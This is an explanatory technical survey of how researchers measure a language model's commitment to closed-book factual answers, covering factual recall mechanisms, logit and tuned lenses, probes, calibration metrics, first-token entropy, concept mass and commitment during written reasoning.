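# Measuring how strongly a language model commits to an answer without retrieval

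## Answering from the weights alone, and how confidence is scored

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine those predictions, and stores many facts about the world in them. When the model gets a factual question and no documents to consult, it must answer from its weights alone, which researchers call closed-book answering. Parametric knowledge is what a model can draw from its weights, as opposed to text that a user or a search system puts in the prompt.

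Wrong closed-book answers often read as fluently as right ones, so researchers measure the model's commitment to an answer. Commitment is how strongly the model's internal state or output probabilities favour one answer over its rivals, whether or not that answer is true. Researchers hope that a strongly favoured answer is more likely to be one the model has learned. How far this holds depends on which quantity they measure and what they compare it with.

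### From a question to an answer

A tokenizer splits a question such as "In which city was Barack Obama born?" into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Chat models also wrap the question in markers that show whose turn it is, so the last token before the answer may not be the last word of the question, as Wei, Fang and colleagues note in *From Parameters to Answers* (2026). The model turns each token into a vector, which is updated by each layer in a stack. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Qwen3-1.7B, the main model in Kazei's *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), has 28 layers, hidden states of 2,048 numbers and a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens.

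Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens: at every position it mixes in material from that position and earlier ones, with weights that it computes afresh for each text. The feed-forward layer then works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to what is already there. In the notation of Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $\ell$ is

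$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ comes from attention and $m$ from the feed-forward layer. Information flows only forwards through the text. At the token "Obama" the model has processed "In which city was Barack" but not "born", so whatever it gathers there about Obama has to serve several possible questions.

After the last layer, the model maps the last token's hidden state to a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. Under greedy decoding, the model emits the most probable token, appends it to the text and runs again, so the same prompt always gives the same answer. An answer may start with "Honolulu" or reach that word only after "Barack Obama was born in". The commitment step is the position where the model selects the answer's content. The same answer can also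 start with different tokens, so a measure called concept mass adds their probabilities.

### How a fact reaches the last token

The standard account of what happens in between comes from Geva and colleagues. They studied GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) on about 1,200 prompts per model, such as "Beats Music is owned by", all of which the model completed correctly. The account has three stages.

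In the early layers, the model adds many things associated with the subject ("Obama") to the hidden state at the subject's last token. Geva and colleagues read this hidden state as a ranking of vocabulary tokens and found that close to half of the top 50 were words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. That share fell by about 88% when they zeroed ten consecutive early feed-forward layers in GPT-2, but by less than 30% when they zeroed attention instead.

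Attention then carries information to the last token of the prompt. To find where this happens, the researchers blocked the last token from attending to chosen positions over a window of layers and measured the answer's probability. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation ("is owned by"), cut it by 35 to 45%. The critical layers for the relation were earlier, so information about the relation reaches the last token before information about the subject.

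Finally, the upper layers extract the one attribute that the question calls for. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the model's eventual answer was the top-ranked token in at least one attention update to the last token. The same token ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, so the attention layers select the answer rather than just copy a finished one across. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) illustrate these stages with Obama's birthplace and use them to analyse LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

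Newer work keeps this outline but revises many of the details, including the idea that a fact sits in one place. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, froze the subject's hidden state at successive layers of LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B to find the point after which the model could answer without processing the subject further. This point came early, at layer 4.6 on average in LLaMA and 8.0 in Qwen. They then fed some of the layers before it hidden states from a different subject to see which layers the model needed. A typical fact required a path of several layers, and 33% of the LLaMA paths and 79% of the Qwen paths skipped at least one layer. For about four in five facts, a second, deeper set of layers could also retrieve the answer, though it remains unclear whether the models use these backups when run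 without intervention.

The leading role of feed-forward layers may also be a peculiarity of some model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, confirmed it for GPT-2-XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, the earliest attention layers contributed more. (Their interventions did not all agree: one way of cutting out those attention layers hardly changed the result, and the authors concluded that the method had failed to suppress them.)

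The most important refinement for measuring commitment is to separate it from availability, because a model can hold information at one token position long before that information controls the output. Agarwal (2026) draws this distinction in *Relation Before Entity*, after copying the last token's hidden state from one prompt into another in four models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. Suppose the receiving prompt asks for the capital of France. From the middle layers on, copying the state from a prompt about the language of France changes the answer to "French". Copying the state from a prompt about the capital of Japan changes the answer to "Tokyo" only if it is done 10 to 16 layers later, depending on the model. However, information about the country is available from the start. In early layers, copying the hidden state at the country's own token changed the answer in 90 to 100% of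 cases, compared with about 2.4% at the last token.

These were fill-in-the-blank prompts, but Wei and colleagues found a similar gap with full questions such as "Which continent is Kenya located in?" In Qwen-2.5-3B, a direction in the hidden state at the end of the question distinguished the country asked about from an alternative at all 36 layers. Removing or reversing that direction measurably weakened the right answer only from layer 28 on. Even at layer 32, reversing it switched only 15 of 96 answers, and removing it switched none.

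Some information also bypasses the subject. When a prompt ties a fact to a date, *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) reports two parallel routes in four open-weight models, one through the subject's last token and one directly from the date to the end of the prompt. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, likewise summarize recent work as showing several mechanisms whose contributions add together. The three stages are therefore more reliable as a rough order of events than as an account of where facts are stored.

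### Reading a hidden state

Since every layer adds to a running sum, one can stop early and ask what the model would output if the remaining layers added nothing. This is the logit lens, which dates from 2020. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write it as

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\,W_U$$

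where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$, LayerNorm is a rescaling step and $W_U$ is the matrix that produces the logits. Applied at the end of the Obama question, it might show "Chicago" in the lead at layer 15 and "Honolulu" from layer 22.

Such readings need care because the lens assumes that middle layers encode things the way the last layer does, and often they don't. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, Belrose and colleagues found that for more than half the layers, the lens's top token was often the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some tokens over others, and its average output differed from the model's real average output by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By comparison, the average outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits.

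Their remedy, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer, a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training adjusts the tuned lens's correction until the lens's reading matches the model's own final distribution as closely as possible. This training doesn't consider whether an answer is correct, so the lens shows the answer the model is moving toward, whether true or false.

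A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on labelled examples to estimate a property such as "this answer will be correct" from a hidden state $h$. It might compute $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, for instance, where $\sigma$ maps any number to the range 0 to 1. Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ to hidden states from questions with known outcomes, then test the probe on questions held back from the fitting. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. Kazei applies it to the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has generated anything. A successful probe shows that information is available in the hidden state, but not that the model uses it, which is the same distinction Agarwal makes.

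### Commitment, possession, correctness and calibration

Suppose a model answers the Obama question with "Chicago" and gives it a probability of 0.9. The model has committed, and it is wrong, since the right answer is Honolulu. (Cheang and colleagues use this very mistake as an illustration: Obama's name often occurs near Chicago in training text.)

The weights may still encode the fact. If asked which US president came from Honolulu, the model might well name Obama, which would mean that the weights encode his birthplace but the ordinary question doesn't elicit it.

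Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so it can't be judged from a single answer. If nine in ten of the answers this model gives at 0.9 are right, the model is well calibrated at that level, and "Chicago" is one of the misses that 0.9 allows for. A model can therefore be strongly committed to a false answer even though it has the true one stored in its weights and is well calibrated. Conversely, a model that has learned nothing about an obscure person can guess a big city and be right.

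### Scoring the score

The most common way to summarize confidence scores across many answers is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so halving every score leaves it unchanged.

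Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the values themselves. One sorts $n$ answers by confidence into $M$ bins of equal width and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, give the formula as

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$. They found T5, BART and GPT-2, strong models at the time, poorly calibrated on question answering.

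The two measures can disagree completely. Take ten answers, five correct ones that all score 0.9 and five wrong ones that all score 0.8. Each of the 25 possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer is in the right order, so AUROC is 1. With ten bins, the 0.9 bin has an accuracy of 1 and a gap of 0.1, while the 0.8 bin has an accuracy of 0 and a gap of 0.8. Each bin holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.45, which is dreadful. The score separates right from wrong flawlessly, and anybody who took 0.8 to mean "probably right" would be wrong every time. Conversely, a score of 0.5 for all ten answers gives an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5: perfectly calibrated and useless for telling them apart. (The binning matters too. With two bins instead of ten, the first example's ECE drops to 0.35, because the overconfident and underconfident answers share a bin and partly cancel.)

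Some papers report a probe's accuracy instead, but accuracy means little without a baseline. The majority-class baseline is the accuracy of always predicting the more common outcome. Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 of Kazei's 784 questions correctly, or 30%, so a detector that labels every response as not correct is 70% accurate.

Kazei also compares probes with a harder baseline, a classifier that sees only features of the prompt, such as its words, length, subject area and expected difficulty. The correctness probe on Qwen3-1.7B beat the best such classifier by 2.4 percentage points, which is within the noise. On two other question sets, PopQA and TriviaQA, the margin for a probe on Llama 3.2 3B was 21 to 25 points. High accuracy can therefore reflect something in the model's internal state or merely the probe's ability to predict which questions are hard.

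### Why look inside at all

A model produces output probabilities with every answer, so using them requires no probe. One problem is that they depend on an answer's wording as well as its meaning. In a multiple-choice example from Jiang and colleagues, the correct answer "devoted" got a probability of 0.04, while its paraphrase "dedicated" got 0.94. Kazei found that the average probability per token was about 0.90 for Qwen3-1.7B's correct responses and 0.86 for the rest, and the two distributions overlapped heavily. Refusals also scored high, because "I don't know" is easy to predict once it has begun.

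The output also drops information. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, asked vision-language models yes-or-no questions about objects in pictures and tried to recover the object's colour. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe on the best hidden layer reached 85% accuracy, while a probe on the top two logits got 14%, where chance is 12%. With a few dozen logits, accuracy rose to 84%, so a fair comparison of hidden layers with the output should use more than one number from the output.

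In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) started with a baseline that combines the prompt, the answer's text, token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples. They then added a probe's score and measured the change in AUROC on two cybersecurity tasks: detecting invented catalogue identifiers and wrong multiple-choice answers.

| Model | Task | Output side only | Hidden state only | Both |
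|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Identifiers | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Identifiers | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 |

The gains range from 0.0016 to 0.0596. They are smallest where the probe performs best on its own, because the output-based baseline already achieves nearly all of that performance. Llama's gain on multiple choice also shrank, to 0.0387, when the baseline included the full text of its response.

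Reading hidden states also requires the model's weights, so most of this research uses open-weight models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, many of them from 2024 or earlier. Companies that sell access to larger models typically expose at most a few top logits.

How much hidden states add may also depend on which answers one compares. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests models that run their hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. Hidden states from early in the reasoning added little to predictions across different questions once the baseline included question difficulty. They could still separate a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question, where difficulty is equal.

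## How probability concentrates on one answer when the model starts to reply

The most direct evidence of commitment is the probability distribution from which the model picks its next token. Three numbers commonly summarize it. Top-token probability is the probability of the likeliest token. Margin is that probability minus the runner-up's. Entropy takes in the whole distribution:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

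It is 0 when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out.

Top probability, margin and entropy can rank the same distributions differently. Suppose one distribution gives 0.5 to each of two tokens, and another gives 0.5 to one token and 0.01 to each of fifty others. The top probability is 0.5 in both. The second distribution has a much larger margin (0.49 against 0), which indicates more commitment, but it also has higher entropy (2.65 against 0.69, with natural logarithms), which indicates less.

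### The first token of the answer

Averaging probability over the whole answer hides the point at which the model commits to it, because the rest of a name is easy to predict once it has begun. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) gives an extreme example in which LLaMA3-8B answers a request about Obama falsely. The probability is near zero up to "Harry Potter" and close to its maximum from "philosopher" on. Longer names also tended to have higher average confidence, which may partly explain why the averaged probabilities in Kazei's study barely separated right answers from the rest.

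Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, therefore use only the first token that carries content, skipping punctuation and openers such as "Answer:". They take the 100 likeliest tokens at that position, rescale their probabilities to sum to 1, and compute

$$\phi_{\text{first}} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log 100}$$

which is 1 when a single token has all the probability and 0 when all 100 are equally likely. They tested the score on 1,000 questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Its main competitor was semantic agreement: sample ten more answers, group them by meaning with a second model, and count how many agree with the original. The first-token score had a mean AUROC of 0.820, against 0.793 for semantic agreement, at about a eleventh of the generation cost. The difference was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of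 model and question set, so "as good as" is a fairer summary than "better". Combining the two scores added just 0.021 on average.

Asking the model how confident it was did worse, with a mean AUROC of 0.700. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, suggests a reason. Four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and either passed it on to a fictitious user or replaced it with "I don't know". The probabilities of the answer options predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for the ratings. The ratings predicted the later decision better than they predicted correctness, typically by 0.13 to 0.20. For the probabilities, the typical gap was only 0.02. Kumaran also calls that decision "commitment", but it is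 about whether to stand behind an answer already given, while the measures here are about which answer the model gives.

### One answer in several wordings

None of the three numbers depends on what the tokens mean. For the question "What is the most populous nation in North America?", a model might give the first token "United" a probability of 0.5, "USA" 0.3 and "America" 0.2, which puts all the probability on one answer. If the last two tokens were "Mexico" and "Canada" instead, half of the probability would be on rival answers, but the top probability would still be 0.5, the margin 0.2, the entropy 1.03 and Gabriel and Wang's score 0.78.

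In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) first described how different wordings of the same answer compete for probability. GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gave "Canada" a higher one than "U.S. of A.". Their main example asks what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The listed answer is "Whirlpool bath", but much of the probability goes to "Bathtub", which is just as good and isn't on the list. To correct for this, they divided each option's probability by its probability after a neutral opening such as "the answer is:", so that rare wordings were no longer penalized for being rare. On CommonsenseQA, the source of the bathtub question, this raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7%.

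Competition between different wordings of the same answer doesn't always matter. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) shows that other wordings can't change the result when the total probability outside the listed options is smaller than the margin between the top two. For example, if "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 is left for all other strings. Even if every one of those strings meant "puddle", its total would be only 0.45.

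The test covered instruction-tuned models, which are trained further on requests and suitable responses, unlike base models, which have only learned to continue text. When the prompt listed the options and included two worked examples, competition between wordings could have affected at most 5% of predictions. Closed-book questions usually don't list the options, so this competition is again a problem for them.

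### Concept mass at the commitment step

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, address it by adding up the wordings. They call the set of all token sequences that express one answer a concept. In "The capital of France is Paris.", the commitment step, $t_c$, is the position of "Paris". The concept mass of an answer $c$ at step $t$ is

$$P_{\text{mass}} = \sum_{w \in F} p_t(w)$$

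Here $p_t(w)$ is the probability the model gives token $w$ at that step, after the question and anything it has already written, and $F$ is the set of tokens that could begin an accepted wording of $c$. To build $F$, the researchers took every accepted answer in the dataset, varied its capitalization and leading space, and kept the first token of each version. $F$ usually contained 12 to 20 tokens.

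Their main illustration is a question whose answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave these probabilities to the first token:

| First token | Probability | Fits the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mos | 0.312 | no |
| Saint | 0.244 | yes |
| C | 0.131 | yes |
| St | 0.115 | yes |

The three tokens that start the right answer have a combined probability of 0.490, and minor variants bring the concept mass to 0.501. Greedy decoding picks the most probable single token, so the model emits "Mos", presumably the start of "Moscow", which is wrong. "Mos" leads "Saint" by 0.068, but when the wordings are grouped by answer, the right answer leads by 0.189. Wiegreffe and colleagues' test would have flagged this case, since 0.444 of the probability lies outside the top two tokens.

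The measure is useful only at the commitment step, $t_c$, where the model settles on an answer. When asked for a short answer, instruction-tuned models mostly begin with it, so Yeom and colleagues set $t_c = 1$. The step is harder to find when the model replies in full sentences. Entropy tends to rise at the commitment step, but in 500 long answers from Qwen3.5-9B, the highest-entropy token was the commitment step only 20% of the time and within one token of it 32% of the time.

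The main experiment put 3,000 questions from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, to each of 18 Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. Half were instruction-tuned and half were base models. An answer counted as wrong if it failed to match any accepted wording, and a wrong answer counted as a commitment failure if the concept mass of the right answer was at least 0.2 at the first token. These are the results for the instruction-tuned models:

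| Model | Accuracy | Errors | Commitment failures (share of errors) | Wrong first token (share of errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 8.3% | 2,751 | 16% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 11.0% | 2,671 | 17% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 24.6% | 2,262 | 26% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29.4% | 2,117 | 32% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 36.4% | 1,908 | 41% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14.8% | 2,559 | 16% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.4% | 2,054 | 28% | 7.6% |
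| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.8% | 2,018 | 33% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 44.7% | 1,659 | 47% | 10.2% |

The last column counts only the commitment failures in which the model's first token, such as "Mos", fits no accepted wording. The threshold of 0.2 is arbitrary, but the rate of commitment failures rises with model size at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.4.

### Did the models know the answer?

Yeom and colleagues conclude that larger models "misfire more often on what they know". Their data support something weaker.

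In about 80% of the commitment failures, the model's first token does fit the right answer, and the answer goes wrong later. If the right answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine", then all the probability on "Adam" counts towards Adam Smith, even if the model was heading for Levine from the start. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge this. They also derive a limit on how far concept mass can stray from the model's actual probability for an answer:

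$$|P_{\text{mass}} - P(c)| \le (1-\gamma) + (K-1)\,\epsilon$$

Here $\gamma$ is the chance that the right answer begins with a listed token when the model is going to give it, $\epsilon$ is the highest such chance for any rival answer, and $K$ is the number of candidate answers. When Levine is among the rivals, $\epsilon$ is 1 and the limit does not restrict the error.

Scoring may add to these cases. Gabriel and Wang had a language model judge the answers and put Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on TriviaQA at 64%. Yeom and colleagues matched strings and got 32.8% for the same model on TriviaQA and NQ-Open together. If the two sets contribute equally, 64% on the first would give 32% overall without a single right answer on the second. The prompts and samples differ, but some of the "errors" are probably right answers in a form that the matching missed. Many of those would begin with an accepted token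 and so pass for commitment failures. (One of the researchers' own examples is puzzling in this respect. They describe "George Washington Carver" as a wrong answer where "George Washington" is right, but it contains the accepted answer and would normally pass a substring match.)

The remaining 2.9 to 10.2% of errors are failures at the first token. Their share grows with model size, but their number hardly grows beyond the mid-sized models, and it falls between the two largest Qwen models (from 128 to 114) and the two largest Llamas (from 178 to 170). Their share stays about the same or rises between these models because the larger one makes fewer errors of other kinds.

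Even these cases seldom resemble the Saint Basil's example. In Qwen3.5-9B, the researchers compared 128 first-token failures with 840 correct answers, all with a concept mass of at least 0.2. The most likely wording of the right answer had an average probability of 0.26 in the failures and 0.78 in the correct cases. An appendix shows that this gap arose mostly because the model gave the right answer less probability in total. The total concept mass was also about 0.26 in the failures and 0.79 in the correct cases. The paper's abstract instead attributes such gaps to dispersal, in which the right answer's probability is split between wordings. Some gap is inevitable, because a wording that is less likely than another token can't have a probability above 0.5.

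In the typical first-token failure of Qwen2.5-72B, the likeliest wording of the right answer holds 99.9% of that answer's total probability across all its wordings, so grouping them adds almost nothing. The wrong token is 1.65 times as probable as all those wordings combined. In the Saint Basil's example, the likeliest wording holds 49% of the right answer's probability, and the wrong token is only 0.62 times as probable as the right answer in all its wordings. In every instruction-tuned model, the median wrong token is more probable than all wordings of the right answer combined. Grouping the 50 likeliest tokens by meaning and choosing the most probable group corrected only 1.8% of these failures in Qwen2.5-72B and 2.4% in Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 6.7% and 5.7% in their base versions.

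So in most first-token failures, the model gave the right answer substantial probability but gave another answer more. A probability of 0.26 on the right name is far more than a model with no relevant knowledge would give it, but it's closer to partial knowledge than to knowing the answer and failing to say it. Other tests are needed to tell whether the fact is stored in the weights ("Facts a model holds but does not produce").

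Concept mass also can't serve as a warning system, because computing it requires the right answer. Its AUROC of 0.82 to 0.94 in the instruction-tuned models therefore can't be fairly compared with the 0.71 to 0.83 for the probability of the emitted token. Concept mass also tracks the rate of correct answers fairly closely, as "When a commitment score can be read as a chance of being right" explains. To use the idea without the right answer, one would have to guess which of the model's most likely tokens share a meaning and group them.

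The paper contradicts itself on longer answers. In the main text, wrong answers from Qwen3.5-9B have an average concept mass of 0.77 at the commitment step, only a little below the 0.92 in correct ones. But an appendix on the same kind of experiment reports essentially no concept mass at any step in wrong answers. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the short-answer results are more reliable.

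### What instruction tuning changes

In the study's first-token failures, large instruction-tuned models gave the wrong token much more probability than their base versions did. The average probability of the wrong token rose with size in the instruction-tuned models, from 0.31 to 0.57 in Qwen and from 0.33 to 0.49 in Llama, but stayed near 0.30 in base models of every size.

Instruction tuning doesn't necessarily make commitment failures a larger share of errors. At the 0.2 threshold, they account for 41% of errors in the tuned Qwen2.5-72B and 42% in its base version. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures are 47% and 40%. The comparison also depends on the threshold, since both base models have the higher share at 0.1 and both tuned models do at 0.4. Tuning would produce this pattern if it mainly pushed middling probabilities towards 0 or 1. The share also rises with size in the Llama base models,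 from 18% at 1 billion parameters to 40% at 70 billion, so instruction tuning can't fully explain the increase with size.

The small Qwen base models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, show rates of 2% or less, but these figures mean little because the study measured concept mass before the models' commitment step. That step comes later because these models tend to start with line breaks, which take over 90% of the first token's probability in the 2B and 4B versions.

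Other work confirms the sharpening by different methods. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure the branching factor, which is the exponential of the average entropy per token:

$$B = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{N} H(Y_{1:N} \mid x)\right)$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $Y_{1:N}$ is an output of $N$ tokens. It can be read as the number of equally likely continuations at a typical step. In the Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, tuning for instructions and human preferences cut it by a factor of 2 to 5 overall, and at the start of the reply by as much as a factor of ten, from 12 to 1.2. The researchers could produce a similar drop in base models by supplying the first few words of a typical assistant's reply. They infer that tuning mostly steers the model onto predictable paths that the base model already has.

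Part of the sharpness may come from a settled style of reply, which carries no information about the facts. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives similar evidence from a task that has no right answer. The prompt states a probability distribution, and the model has to produce outputs that follow it over many calls. Error is measured by total variation distance, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. The distance was larger for tuned versions than for their base models, by 0.15 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.26 for Mistral-7B and 0.34 for Qwen2.5-7B. Further training on other text without instructions did not have this effect. A first-token probability of 0.9 may therefore reflect different degrees of support for an answer in a tuned model and in its base version.

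### Commitment before the answer is written

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so the first token of the reply no longer shows which answer the model will choose. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring, at any point in the reply, how probable each possible answer would be if the model had to state it next.

This requires a finite set of answers, such as yes and no, and a list of wordings for each. The score of a wording $y$, given everything written up to the current state $\xi$, is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities:

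$$S(y \mid \xi) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid \xi, y_{<t})$$

The score of an answer $a$ adds up the probabilities of all wordings in its list $\Sigma(a)$:

$$S(a \mid \xi) = \log \sum_{y \in \Sigma(a)} \exp S(y \mid \xi)$$

For a yes-or-no question, the difference between the two answers is a single number, the log-odds:

$$\delta = S(\text{yes} \mid \xi) - S(\text{no} \mid \xi)$$

Suppose that partway through a reply, the wordings for "yes" have a total probability of 0.030 and those for "no" have 0.004. Then $\delta = \log 7.5 \approx 2.0$, and rescaling the two totals to sum to 1 gives "yes" a probability of 0.88. Zhang and colleagues call this rescaling a projection onto the answer set. It discards the other 96.6% of the probability, which belongs to continuations that don't state an answer yet.

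Like concept mass, the measure adds up the probabilities of different wordings of an answer. But it scores each wording as a whole, so "Adam Smith" and "Adam Levine" would get separate scores, and it can be computed without knowing which answer is right. However, someone must list the candidate answers in advance.

Zhang and colleagues define the commitment time as the earliest point before the answer appears at which $|\delta|$ is at least 2, the leading answer is the one the model eventually gives, and that answer stays in the lead from then on. A single high value of $\delta$ is therefore not enough on its own. The lead time is the number of tokens from the commitment time to the written answer. The researchers don't restart the model partway through its reply to see what it answers, because under greedy decoding it would reproduce the rest of the same reply and seem committed from the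 first token.

The experiments tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct on four small arithmetic tasks with a fixed layout. In three of them, the model had to decide whether the sum of four numbers is even, writing out two partial sums, the total and its parity before giving a verdict. In the fourth, it had to say whether one sum is larger than another. The average lead time was 17 to 20 tokens in the parity tasks, where the verdict came after 41 to 54 tokens, and 31 tokens in the comparison task, where the verdict came after 37 tokens.

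The comparison task is the most instructive because the model was right in only 54 of 64 cases, an accuracy of 0.844. By Zhang and colleagues' criteria, 62 of the 64 replies reached commitment, and in all 62 the model went on to give the favoured answer. The definition guarantees this match, because a reply only counts as committed if the leading answer stays in front until the end and is the one the model writes. The definition does not require the answer to be correct, and 8 of the 10 wrong replies also met it.

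The wrong replies committed later than the correct ones, 19 tokens before the verdict rather than 33, and their final $|\delta|$ averaged 6.2 rather than 13.8. The leading answer also changed 5.5 times on average in the wrong replies, compared with 0.7 in the correct ones. With only eight wrong cases, this is only a hint that how a model reaches its answer may help indicate whether the answer is correct, even when the fact that it committed does not.

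The definition requires the finished reply, so an observer can't use it to decide when to stop reading. Zhang and colleagues tried a rule that can be applied during the reply, which was to stop once $|\delta|$ reaches 2 and the same answer has led for the last three tokens. In the parity tasks, this rule fired almost as soon as the reply began and picked the eventual answer 51 to 52% of the time, no better than chance. The model can therefore strongly favour an answer before it has done any of the arithmetic, and then switch. Rules tuned on other replies picked the eventual answer 90 to 100% of the time. Most of these rules also waited until the layout was well under way.

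The lead times also need some caution, because part of the lead in the parity tasks is just the distance between two lines of output. The model writes "even" or "odd" on the line before the verdict, so a human reader can see the answer before the software detects "Verdict:". This may be why the lead fell to between 3.5 and 4.7 tokens in a rerun with stricter formatting, although it remained at 13.7 in the comparison task.

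$\delta$ also does not seem to control the answer. When the researchers pushed the hidden state in a direction that should raise or lower $\delta$, the largest average shift was 0.12, compared with a typical margin of 2.6, and none of the written answers changed.

Arithmetic also differs from recalling facts. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used questions closer to factual recall and two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They cut off the model's reasoning at successive points, prompted it for an answer, and compared the probabilities of the four options. They also trained probes on the hidden states to predict the final choice. On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly call for recall, both methods could often identify the final answer from the start of the reasoning, well before another model reading the text could.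 On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, both methods started near chance and improved gradually. Stopping once the probe's confidence was high saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, at similar accuracy. When a model can recall a fact directly, much of its written reasoning may therefore come after it has chosen an answer.

However, a model's early answer can still change. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which models receive increasingly long portions of a reasoning trace and have to answer directly each time. A model counts as committed only once its answer is correct and stays correct at every later point, whereas Zhang and colleagues' definition doesn't require correctness. By this standard, models mostly committed near the end of the trace. They could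 often answer correctly from the prompt alone, but then lost the right answer as the reasoning went on. These were algorithmic tasks, where each step can disturb the result of the one before, so the finding may not carry over to simple recall.

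## How the answer takes shape across the layers

Even when a model's reply begins with the answer, its preference for that answer builds gradually over the layers. Researchers who track this with the logit lens mostly measure the entropy of each layer's distribution, along with the rank and negative log-probability (cross-entropy) of the model's eventual answer in that distribution.

The table below follows the Obama question through a 32-layer model. The numbers are invented, and three cities share all the probability.

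| Layer | Honolulu | Chicago | New York | Entropy | Rank of Honolulu | Cross-entropy of Honolulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 1.10 | 3 | 1.20 |
| 15 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 2 | 1.90 |
| 22 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 32 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.11 |

Entropy is fairly low at layer 15, but the top answer there is Chicago, which is not the model's final answer. Entropy then rises as Honolulu overtakes Chicago. If Honolulu takes the lead at layer 22 and keeps it, the question's prediction depth is 22, the layer from which the top answer no longer changes. The prediction depth is known only after the last layer has run.

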